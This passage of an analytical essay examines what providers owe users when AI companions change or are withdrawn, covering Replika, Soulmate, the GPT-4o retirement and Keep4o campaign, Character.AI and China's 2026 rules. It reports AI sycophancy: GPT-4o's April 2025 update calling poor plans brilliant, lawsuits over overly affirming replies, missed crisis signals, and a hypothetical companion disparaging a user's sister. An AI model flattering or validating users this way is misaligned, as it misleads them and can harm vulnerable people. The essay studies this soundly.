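The restored version soon began to change. Jagex let players vote on proposed additions, at first requiring 75% approval and later 70%. After one such vote, it added sailing in 2025, the first entirely new skill in the old game. A player from 2007 would recognise *Old School RuneScape* but would also find much that didn't exist then. Most voters apparently wanted a say in changes to the game more than they wanted it kept as it was, and anyone who wanted no changes was outvoted.

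Blizzard, the maker of *World of Warcraft*, resisted for longer. Fans had been running copies of the early game on their own servers, and the largest, Nostalrius, closed in 2016 under legal threat from Blizzard. Blizzard announced an official version in 2017 and released *World of Warcraft Classic* in August 2019, based on the game as it was in 2006.

Blizzard's engineers still had the 2006 program and its data. They got the old program running, but it brought back old bugs and didn't work with the company's current login, security and server systems. So they adapted the modern program to read the old data. The monsters, maps and combat figures came from 2006, while much of the underlying software was new. Sonos had said its old app would no longer work properly with its newer software. Blizzard's experience suggests that a maker can sometimes overcome that problem if it has kept the essential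 files and will pay for perhaps two years of work.

In 2021, Blizzard moved the main group of *Classic* players to the first expansion, as it had in the original game, but kept separate servers for people who wanted to stay on the earlier version. Those servers are closer to true version pinning than *Old School RuneScape* is.

Both companies acted because a large paying audience wanted the old game, and neither accepted a general duty to bring back old versions. Campaigners have since asked for laws on what publishers must do when they shut a game down. The closest equivalent for a companion so far is Replika's 2023 decision to let people with older accounts return to the earlier version, though that came within weeks of the version's removal rather than years later.

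### Second Sight

People who received the Argus II, a retinal implant made by the American company Second Sight, could not switch to something else the way a player who dislikes the new *RuneScape* can. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which turned them into signals for electrodes on the retina. Blind users saw patterns of light that helped some of them find a doorway or follow a kerb. Second Sight stopped making the implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. In 2022 the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported that more than 350 people worldwide had received the company's implants and that those who still had them could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts.

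If the processor broke, no other company's processor would work with the electrodes. Getting another implant or removing the dead one would have required another operation. Popular Science describes a harsher case, in which surgeons removed an experimental brain implant from a woman with epilepsy after its maker ran out of money. The implant had reportedly reduced her seizures from three a month to none.

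These patients had a claim to continued support regardless of how they felt about the device. The maker had put a part in their bodies that only it could service, and when the part failed, they lost an ability. Carla's position is different because if she needs someone to talk to about her sister, she could use another chatbot tonight. If she needs Wendell in particular, there may be no substitute. She would then be closer to the patients in how few alternatives she has, though not in what she stands to lose.

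### Grief, obligation and being alone

The grief in these cases was real but is a poor measure of what the makers owed. Aibo's owners held funerals even though Sony had kept repairing the dogs for eight years after it stopped making them. People may not need a relationship with a machine to react this way. In *It was Tragic* (2025), an experiment on switching off an industrial robot, participants associated its final movement with death. The researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, so the feeling may have faded within the hour, but either way it would be strange to conclude that the manufacturer owed them anything.

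Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute compilation of children distressed by Moxie's shutdown, then asked who was responsible and whether the service should have to continue. Support for requiring it to continue nearly equaled opposition, and many people were unsure. This split is striking because the video was likely to win sympathy for the children. However, none of the participants was chosen for having owned a Moxie, and 72 people can't represent the country.

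Some opponents asked who would pay for the servers of a bankrupt company, and others thought the attachment was itself unhealthy. Participants who blamed Embodied mostly pointed to its choices. It had advertised the robot as a companion, designed it so that children would become attached, made it useless without servers, and had no plan for what would happen if the company failed. Several wanted a final update that would keep basic functions running, which is a much smaller demand than keeping the service running forever. On this view, a maker's obligation comes from what it encouraged and what it could have prevented, and grief matters mainly as a sign of how much was at stake.

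The comparison with games and fandoms is also weaker because Carla has lost the only other participant in her relationship. When *Uru* closed, each player lost a place but kept the other players, who could confirm what had happened there and help rebuild it. Carla may find sympathy in a forum for people with AI companions, but its members never met Wendell. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users who tried to recreate their companions on other platforms each had to do it alone.

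Carla has one advantage over the fans, since her move doesn't depend on anyone else choosing the same destination. Many other customers also use Wendell's model, and they could campaign for its return as *RuneScape*'s players did. If they succeeded, each of them would still have to supply their own companion's description and memories. If the provider had deleted those, Carla would get the old model back but have to start with a new companion, just as Jagex's players got the old world back but had to start with new characters.

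## Whether the companion survives the update, and what its loss does to users

If Carla's provider restored the old model without her history, she might feel that Wendell had returned, or that she was talking to a stranger with Wendell's voice. Two users could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether the companion was the same, because the question has three parts.

The first part of the question is whether the system still has the weights, instructions, memory, router and filters that produced last month's replies, which the provider can check in its own records. The second is whether the companion replies as it used to when given the same conversation. Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a tester would need access to both versions to run each many times on the same conversations and compare the spread of answers. The third is whether Carla regards it as the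 same companion, which only she can answer.

The questions of whether the companion survives an update and whether its user feels a loss often have different answers. A stricter filter leaves the weights and memory unchanged, but Wendell now refuses a subject it used to discuss readily. If the provider swapped in new weights whose replies nobody could tell from the old ones, Carla would carry on as before, though she might feel differently if she found out.

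Do and colleagues avoid the question of identity by asking what the user can still do. Technical continuity, which the revived Moxie robots had, requires only that the service remain accessible. Relational continuity also requires that the features that sustained the relationship survive. A provider can apply both tests before it makes a change. The tests work well when a service closes, since both kinds of continuity end together, but less well when part of the companion remains.

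### Three hard cases

In the first case, the provider keeps the weights but wipes the memory. Wendell is as dry as ever but no longer knows about the sister. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that a classifier had marked as probably written by teenagers. They argue that a companion feels like a partner because it responds to what the user says, seems to share a past with them, and seems like a particular someone. A wipe removes only the shared past, but Carla loses a year of evenings with Wendell. Someone who uses Wendell for five minutes of banter on the bus might hardly notice. Carla could also tell Wendell everything again, which a member of the community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* recommended as a way to grow closer.

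A provider can also replace the weights and keep the memory, as happened to ChatGPT users who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Some members of the same community wrote that they had moved their companions to GPT-5 with saved conversations and custom instructions. Another was grieving because her companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". One user reported that GPT-5 had described itself as "not the same being". That reply is poor evidence of whether the companion survived, because a model can't inspect its predecessor, and a differently worded question might well have produced the opposite answer.

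When Character.AI introduced a new model called PipSqueak 2, users complained that their characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. Do and colleagues nevertheless judged that relational continuity had survived, because the same features remained available. They judged that the withdrawal of GPT-4o had broken it, because users lost access to an identifiable model. This rule is easy to apply in advance, but it gives more weight to the loss of a named model than to how much the companion changed. A company could therefore improve its score by not telling users which model they were talking to.

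In the third case, the provider adds a filter that blocks one kind of talk. Do and colleagues found five such events and counted them all as breaks in relational continuity, even though users could still open the app and talk. Whether a filter breaks continuity depends on the user. A filter on romantic talk would end the main activity of some relationships but would not affect Carla, who talks to Wendell about her sister. One change can therefore preserve relational continuity for most users and break it for a minority, and a single score for the whole event does not reflect this difference.

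### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika's filter change of February 2023 is the best-documented example of the third case. After Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play without warning. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and according to Boles, some of them took the sudden refusals as a romantic rejection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that users afterwards called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized".

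Luka let only the older accounts return to the earlier version, which makes sense if the company was trying to repair a loss, since newer customers had never had the feature. The Italian authority continued its investigation and fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025.

As systems, these companions had changed little. They kept their names and histories and could still talk about almost everything, but many users felt that someone else had taken their companion's place. In a survey shortly after the removal, users who perceived a greater change in the companion's identity also reported more mourning and worse mental health, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship scientists. The survey can't show which came first. Perceiving a change may have made people feel worse, or people who already felt bad may have perceived one more readily.

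Restoring a model doesn't always satisfy the users who lost it. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, one member of the *My Boyfriend is AI* community counted it among the five best days of her life. Another complained that the restored version was far stricter than before and wouldn't go further than a kiss.

### Mourning and disappointment

The survey is part of a project led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. His team first described the Replika case in a working paper on "identity discontinuity", then added ChatGPT and published *Mourning the loss of AI companions* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. For that study, they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates: Replika's removal of erotic role-play and the replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5.

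| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mention mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The negative share rose by 25 points among Replika users and by 13 among ChatGPT users. Boles notes that the larger rise among Replika users fits Replika's focus on intimate relationships. It could also have other causes. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika's users got no warning. Replika also removed a specific activity, while ChatGPT changed in tone. With only two events, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

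A negative post is also not necessarily a sad one, since it could come from someone furious about a bug. To test whether users would mourn, the team asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion and rate how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn. The users answered the same questions about a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car, and about a pet. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that the companion did not stand out for disappointment, but ranked above every other technology for mourning, second only to a beloved pet.

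This result is useful because it separates two feelings that a count of angry posts combines. But it is a forecast by people who had not lost anything, and people are often bad at predicting how upset they will be. The team also ran controlled experiments for the published study and concluded that an update causes separation distress, not just disappointment, when it disrupts the companion's perceived identity. That supports the interpretation of the Replika survey in which the perceived change comes first.

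Attachment seems to vary widely between products. Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users rated the chatbot below every human relationship they were asked about. But on both products' forums, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old one back. Some users of a general assistant may therefore grieve its loss even if the average user is not close to it.

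### How users interpret an ending

Human friendships can fade as people move away or lose interest. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes that relationships with AI have no such natural endpoint, and treats this as a possible source of harm, along with the risk that the company withdraws the product. The paper acknowledges that the argument is speculative, but it would help explain why users have so little idea how to behave when a companion ends.

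Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, gave its users about a week's notice and no help with the transition. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of them around the time of the shutdown for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Most described a complex event, both technical and emotional. Many called it a death, and some meant this literally. Others compared it to a break-up or to software becoming obsolete, and the same person could use more than one of these descriptions. Some users held digital funerals. Many tried to recreate the companion on another platform, so they seem to have believed that it could survive the loss of the entire original system.

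Poonsiriwong and colleagues explain how people can believe this. They collected 307,717 usable posts from five Reddit communities, used a language model to pick out those that might concern an ending, and read about 800 of them closely, stopping when further posts added nothing new. Many users treated the companion as separate from the company's technology. They wrote of a partner who was "running in Kindroid", another companion app, after starting on GPT. When a filter interrupted, they blamed the company or the "stock" model and assumed their companion was still there behind it.

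So a user may think that the companion survives but the relationship has become impossible. Whether users think the change is reversible affects what they do next. Those who thought it was reversible tended to keep trying repairs, including the user who repeatedly reloaded her archives and called it an addiction. Those who thought it was final tended to look back on the relationship, accept the loss and move on. Users also found more closure in endings they had chosen themselves. If this is right, a provider that hints an old model might return, without saying when or whether it will, could prolong the distress it hopes to ease.

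Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found the most intense grief among people who gave the companion a personal name, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner. The association is hard to interpret because the researchers judged both the humanising and the grief from the wording of the same posts, so an expressive writer would score high on both.

These studies do not show how common such endings are. The language model flagged 86,551 posts, and the researchers write of more than 80,000 posts discussing endings. But when they read a random sample of 500 posts, only 50 qualified, which would suggest a total of about 31,000. The 16.73% figure for discussions of model updates and loss in *My Boyfriend is AI* is based on 1,506 of the community's top-ranked posts. Just over a quarter of those discussions, or between 4% and 5% of all the posts, described rupture or bereavement. The usual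 share may be lower, because the sample ended in August 2025, the month GPT-5 appeared, and popular posts may be more dramatic than ordinary ones.

### Thirty disruptions compared

Almost all of this evidence comes from a few well-known cases. Do and colleagues collected 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, starting from a list of 79 apps with at least a million downloads and adding services that had shut down. They included a disruption only if the platform caused it and it affected people with existing companions. They also required a record of complaints, unless users lost access altogether. The sample therefore leaves out updates that nobody minded and can't show what share of updates cause trouble.

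The researchers sorted the events by what changed for the user:

| Type of disruption | Events | Events that broke relational continuity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | 11 | 11 | Soulmate's shutdown |
| Change to the underlying model | 4 | 1 | An April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | 1 | Replika's erotic role-play |
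| Limits on how much users can talk or keep | 7 | 4 | Chai's trial of showing only the last 14 days of chat |
| Limits on what users can talk about | 5 | 5 | ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations |
| Loss of one way to reach the companion | 2 | 0 | SpicyChat's removal from Apple's App Store |

They recorded the reasons separately. Safety or legal compliance was the reason for 15 events, commercial or organisational trouble for 11 and ordinary product development for 5, with one event counted twice. The same reason could lead to different changes. Replika lost a feature because of pressure over safety, while Character.AI responded to similar pressure by barring users under 18 from open-ended chat.

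Each event was then scored high or low on four risk factors. Relational discontinuity was high if the change removed or substantially restricted something that supported the relationship (22 of the 30 events). Population vulnerability was high if the change directly affected a group such as children or people with a health condition (9 events). Communication deficit was high if users weren't adequately told beforehand what would change, for whom and when (20 events). Transition-support deficit was high if the company offered no concrete help, such as an export, temporary access to the old model, a refund or a farewell (22 events). An apology did not count.

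Replika's removal of erotic role-play scored high on everything except population vulnerability. A week's notice was enough to give Soulmate a low score on communication deficit. The categories are coarse because a week's notice counts the same as six months', and a chat export counts the same as a working local version.

#### The statistical model

Do and colleagues measured distress around 19 of the 30 events, those with a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. They gathered 7,096,739 posts and comments from 44 communities, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. They used text classifiers to estimate the daily share of posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They also used a list of words common in grief forums to measure how positive and how emotionally intense the language was.

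They then fitted an interrupted time-series model, which uses the period before an event to predict what would have followed without it. Leaving out some detail, it takes this form:

`level on day t = baseline + b × t + controls + D × (θ + ψ × t)`

Here *t* is the number of days from the disruption, *b* is the trend before it, and *D* is 0 before the disruption and 1 from that day on. θ is the immediate jump, and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The controls are the same measures taken from communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If people across Reddit were gloomier that week, these controls can account for part of the rise.

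The model estimates all 19 jumps together. Estimates for events with few posts are noisy, so the model pulls them towards the results for similar events. It also tests whether events that scored higher on a risk factor had larger jumps.

#### The average effect

For a disruption with an average risk profile, suicidal expression jumped by 0.1092 on the log-odds scale, an 11.5% increase in the odds (*e*^0.1092 ≈ 1.115). The absolute increase is small when such posts are rare. If 2% of a community's posts expressed suicidal thoughts before the event, about 2.2% would afterwards, or two more posts in every thousand. The odds of anxiety rose by 10.1% and those of stress by 5.8%, and the language of grief became more intense. There was no reliable average jump in loneliness or depression.

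These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for suicidal expression runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%, so it includes zero, as does the interval for grief intensity. The lower ends of the intervals for anxiety and stress are just above zero. Do and colleagues chose which effects to report by a different rule, under which they expect no more than 5% of those effects to have the wrong sign. A reader can be fairly confident that suicidal expression rose after an average disruption, but not about how much.

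The classifiers are another reason for caution. They work from words and short phrases, and the one for suicidal expression was trained on a forum for suicidal people. Companion users often write that a company has "killed" a partner or that they watched her "die". Such posts might raise the suicidal expression score even when the writer isn't thinking of suicide, and they are probably most common when a companion disappears altogether.

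#### Which disruptions were worse

Relational discontinuity, in which an event removed the relationship's main features, was the factor most consistently linked with a worse immediate response. Compared with events that left those features in place, these events raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 45.6% (interval about 10% to 91%) and the odds of loneliness by a further 35.2%. Posts about them also used more positive words from the grief list, which may reflect people writing fondly about what they had lost.

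Where a company offered no transition support, the odds of loneliness rose by a further 49.2%, with an interval from about 7% to 108%. This extra loneliness then declined by 3.8% a day, a rate that would eliminate it in ten or eleven days. Do and colleagues report nine differences in immediate response, but only three have intervals that exclude zero. Two are for loneliness, including this one, and the third is for suicidal expression.

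Companies that offer chat exports may also have more money, write better announcements or make gentler changes, and 19 events are too few to tell whether the exports themselves prevent loneliness. But the result justifies a proper trial. A provider could offer export and temporary access to the old model to some users a few weeks before others, and both are cheap compared with keeping the model forever.

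Population vulnerability made no detectable difference, but this is weak reassurance about children. Few events had a high vulnerability score, and a forum for all of an app's users may not reflect how its youngest users react. Parents in the Moxie study described a lot of distress.

### Whether a warning helps

Experimental and observational findings differ somewhat on whether advance notice helps. In the experiment reported in *No Time to Say Goodbye* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that a warning reduced the sense of loss. Do and colleagues found no immediate benefit from good communication across the 19 events they studied. The only difference appeared later, when expressions of depression grew by an extra 1.4% a day after poorly announced changes, but the interval for that estimate includes zero.

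Timing may be part of the explanation. Do and colleagues gave each event a single date and did not model the announcement separately from the change. If users learned in March that their companion would go in April, some of their distress would appear in March and be counted as background. The jump in April would then be smaller, which should make warnings look more helpful than they are, so it is a little surprising that no immediate benefit appeared. But a warning as short as Soulmate's counted as good communication, which could hide the value of longer ones.

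The benefit of notice probably depends on what people can do with it. *After the lights go out*, a 2026 study of posts on the Chinese social network Weibo about an AI agent's shutdown, notes that users can still save information and plan a move between the announcement and the closure. After that, the original channel is gone. With a month's notice, Carla could export her conversations, ask Wendell to describe its own manner in detail and try that description in another model. If the app offered no export and no farewell of its own, she could use the month only to say goodbye. The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that this may have some value too.

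### From distress to lasting harm

All the Reddit studies measure language, and none assessed anyone clinically. Someone who writes "I can't cope" may be in danger or just having a bad evening. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026) concludes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. Grief is not in itself an illness, and *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on mental-health apps, adds that distress after the sudden withdrawal of a support service may be an expected response, and may be as much a consumer protection issue as a psychiatric one.

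How long the distress lasts is also unclear. The increase in negative Replika posts lasted nearly a month, whereas the extra loneliness in the larger comparison faded within two weeks. Both can be true because people can keep complaining about a company after they stop feeling lonely. But the first study ended after 30 days and the second after 14, so neither can show who had recovered by the summer. People who gave up on the app and left Reddit would also be missing from the data, whether they felt better or worse.

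The people who post are not typical users either. Boles quotes De Freitas's prediction that they react more extremely than the average person, perhaps partly because they have fewer friends offline. They are also more enthusiastic. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit, 3.0% described a net harm, and 1.7% mentioned suicidal thoughts. A member of such a community has more to lose from an update than someone who asks a chatbot for advice twice a month. To learn about ordinary users, a provider would need to survey a random sample before a planned update and again a week, three months and a year later, and compare them with a group that keeps the old version for longer.

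Even a good average could miss the people most at risk. The paper on discontinuation effects warns that losing the AI may be much more dangerous in rare cases, such as for users with delusional attachments. If one user in 10,000 were such a case, an app with 12 million users would have 1,200 of them, but a survey of 2,000 users would probably include none.

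## When the behaviour users want kept is also a hazard

Someone with a delusional attachment to a companion may be in danger when the provider removes it, but may also have been in danger while using it. Milder cases raise the same difficulty, because some traits people like in a companion, such as its readiness to take their side, can also harm them. OpenAI struggled with this problem from April 2025 to February 2026, when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o, withdrew the model, brought it back, diverted some of its conversations to other models and finally retired it.

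### GPT-4o from rollback to retirement

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made it overly flattering, so it might call a user's poor plan brilliant. OpenAI was able to roll the update back within days because it still had the previous version and few people had had time to grow attached to the new one.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Wu recounts that the launch demonstration included a eulogy OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write for itself. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company would give plenty of notice if it ever deprecated GPT-4o. Later that month OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's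 improvements over GPT-4o, which meant it was offering subscribers a model it considered worse in this respect.

In September OpenAI tried to compromise by announcing a router that would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen partway through a conversation on an emotional topic. Subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, but a companion built on it might now sound different just when the user was upset.

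On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth. It also said newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating and promised, "we'll always be clear about what's changing and when". That promise sets no minimum notice period, and 15 days is hard to reconcile with Altman's "plenty" of notice.

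Other customers kept access for longer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions) until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, and OpenAI promised them advance notice before any retirement there. However, it has never offered them a dated snapshot of the last version that ChatGPT users knew. Individual subscribers kept their old conversations, but new replies would come from a newer model.

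### What 0.1% of users means in people

OpenAI partly justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say how many people that was. In October 2025 the company had put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million, and 0.1% of that is 800,000. The number would be lower if OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users, though a daily count also misses anyone who talked to GPT-4o only at weekends.

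The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could use it. GPT-4o was open only to subscribers, who had to select it from a menu. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers, which is still a small minority. Low use is a fair reason to stop spending money on a model, but it doesn't measure how much each remaining user had to lose.

By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it also faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*. The best-known case involving ChatGPT is that of Adam Raine, a California teenager whose family says the chatbot played a role in his suicide. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* says his death has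 shaped how American lawmakers think about such products.

These are allegations, and a lawsuit can't show how often a model harms or helps people. It is also uncertain whether the suits caused the retirement. The OECD entry, an AI-written summary, says they did, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention them and gave low use and better replacements as the reasons.

### What the Keep4o campaign asked for

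Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag, published on X between August 2025 and March 2026 in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini classified the 57,419 posts that were clear enough. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two reasons. The most common reason was trust or an ongoing relationship (36.73%), followed by the model's style and the quality of its replies (30.60%), users' rights (29.25%), the lack of an equivalent alternative (28.18%) and wider social or ethical concerns (25.19%). Only 11.35% cited personalised help or a history of working together.

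The demands are more useful for deciding what a provider could have done differently. About 27,560 posts made at least one demand. The table lists the main demands about what OpenAI should do about a model, with a judgement of whether each is compatible with fixing a hazard.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand | Compatible with a safety fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose and explain changes, and take responsibility for them | 46.26% | Yes |
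| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.14% | Only if a fix outside the model works |
| Stop routing, filters and other changes to its behaviour | 20.85% | No, if one of these is the fix |
| Let users choose a model and refuse a switch | 19.82% | Partly, for informed adults |
| Give fair notice, time to move and an adequate replacement | 11.62% | Yes, unless the danger is urgent |
| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 3.54% | Yes for preservation; self-hosting ends the provider's control |
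| Pay compensation or offer other redress | 1.13% | Yes |

Refunds ended the Revolv dispute, but they would have satisfied few of these campaigners, since only 311 posts asked for redress. OpenAI could have met the most common demand, for openness and responsibility, even while withdrawing the model.

These percentages are provisional. Wu checked the coding of reasons on 200 posts by comparing how five language models and one person coded them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the person and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons. Nobody has yet checked the coding of demands this way. The order of the first two demands could easily change, though the coding would have to be very poor for compensation to turn out to be a common demand. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten each, so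 a few persistent campaigners could have a large influence on the percentages.

An earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), examined 1,482 English posts from the first outcry, published by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% a dependence on it for work or other tasks. One creative professional called the model's removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Another user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

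Lai also tested whether people who felt deprived of a choice protested differently. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 51.6% did. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal. The measures may partly overlap, since complaining about losing a choice is already close to talking about rights. But the result fits the idea that the way a provider handles a withdrawal can create a separate grievance, which the provider could avoid even if the withdrawal were justified.

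### Whether the newer models were colder or safer

Campaigners often said that GPT-4o's successors lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They used 14 scripts, each with ten messages from an imaginary user, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran every script five times on each of three OpenAI models and had another language model score each of the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

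| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy: recognising and responding to feelings | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection: noticing danger and responding to it | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety: avoiding harmful advice and leaving some matters to professionals | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy between models could be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting a crisis but gave riskier advice. In the panic attack script, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

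Averages hid the worst failures. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 on the second and third messages, and in two of the five runs the model failed to recognise the crisis at that stage. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In another script, a lonely retiree grows dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's barely changed.

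Keeman and Keeman's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. One of the three models they tested, GPT-5-mini, is smaller than the models most GPT-4o subscribers moved to. The researchers used the API with a short, neutral prompt, so the models had none of the memories or custom instructions that make up a companion. All three models scored near the top of the empathy scale, which leaves little room to detect differences in humour, rhythm or warmth. The scoring software belongs to a company that one of the researchers founded, and no clinician has yet checked its scores. The researchers also didn't measure flattery, GPT-4o's best-known fault.

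The results on crisis detection are more persuasive because the gaps were large and appeared at identifiable points in the scripts. They suggest that GPT-4o had a fault that a satisfied user would be unlikely to notice. They also weaken the claim that newer models are simply safer, since a user who wanted advice about medication might have been better off with the old one.

### Pinning a version also pins its faults

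If Carla's provider pinned the model behind Wendell, it would keep producing the dry jokes she likes, but it would also keep missing any warning signs it missed before. The provider could add a filter, a router or a new instruction to catch those signs, but any of these updates might change Wendell. The provider therefore can't promise both that a companion will never change and that every serious fault it finds will be corrected. A continuity commitment has to specify which promise takes priority, and in what circumstances.

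The conflict is more severe when the provider can't separate the fault from what users value. Users don't choose a companion because it overlooks signs of self-harm, so a provider could in principle fix that without changing its humour. Flattery is harder to remove without losing something users value. Suppose Carla tells her companion, Wendell, that her sister has stopped answering her calls, and Wendell replies that the sister has always been selfish and Carla deserves better. That may comfort Carla but also make her less likely to ring her sister again. A corrected Wendell would ask whether something had happened to the sister. Carla could fairly call that reply less supportive, because the correction removes a harmful remark that also comforted her.

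The users who remain on a pinned version may be more vulnerable, on average, as time passes. When a new model becomes the default, people with little attachment to the old one switch, and those who stay are probably the most attached. So even if an old model has very few users, an unusually large share of them could be at risk of harm, whether they keep it or lose it.

### Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat from minors

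In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its companions by 25 November. Keeman and Keeman recount that this followed lawsuits alleging that conversations with its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe distress. Until the cut-off, the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then gradually lowered the limit.

The restriction was narrower than withdrawing a model because adults kept their companions, but a 16-year-old who talked to a character every night still lost it completely. The gradual reduction was unusual and close to the planned ending that researchers recommended after Moxie's shutdown. A shrinking time limit can ease someone out of a habit, but it doesn't give them anyone else to talk to. The effect on the teenagers who lost access remains unknown.

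### China's rules and the removal of user-made companions

China's government went further by regulating emotional dependence itself, for adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on 10 April 2026 that took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and customer service bots are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

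Several articles bear on changes and endings. The table follows the full text in a Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Article | Duty of the provider |
|---|---|
| 8 | Not to cater to users so excessively that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships |
| 10 | To set safety requirements for upgrades and termination, as well as for launch and operation |
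| 14 | Not to offer minors virtual partners or relatives |
| 16 | To let users copy and delete their chat history |
| 20 | To tell users in advance before ending a service, or announce it promptly if advance notice is impossible |
| 24 | To restrict functions, suspend the service or take similar action if it finds a major safety risk |

Article 20 requires notice but sets no minimum period. The measures don't require a farewell period, a refund or a way to move a character to another service. The right to copy covers chats, which are of limited use without the system that produced them. Article 10 mentions upgrades only to ensure that they are safe, so a provider could comply and still change a companion beyond recognition.

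These articles do not ban virtual partners for adults, but the biggest platforms removed user-made characters for everyone. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June, and Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao followed in July. Just Security points out that the rules do not make clear what "sustained emotional interaction" means, and that all three companies responded by removing custom characters and keeping the general assistant. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) notes that people also used these characters to learn languages and write stories, so the removal affected many users who were not emotionally dependent on them.

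The companies may have had other motives too. Doubao's notice attributed the closure to a "product adjustment". An industry observer quoted in Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026) suggested that the platforms also wanted to spend less on a business with poor commercial prospects. The fines are unlikely to have worried them, since the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The regulators' power to order a service to close is a more serious threat.

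#### What the platforms offered before the shutdown

Doubao announced the closure on the evening of 3 July, 12 days in advance. IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) reports that users could still view their characters' details and old conversations until 15 October, and save them by taking screenshots or exporting text. Doubao also directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, where they could create new characters.

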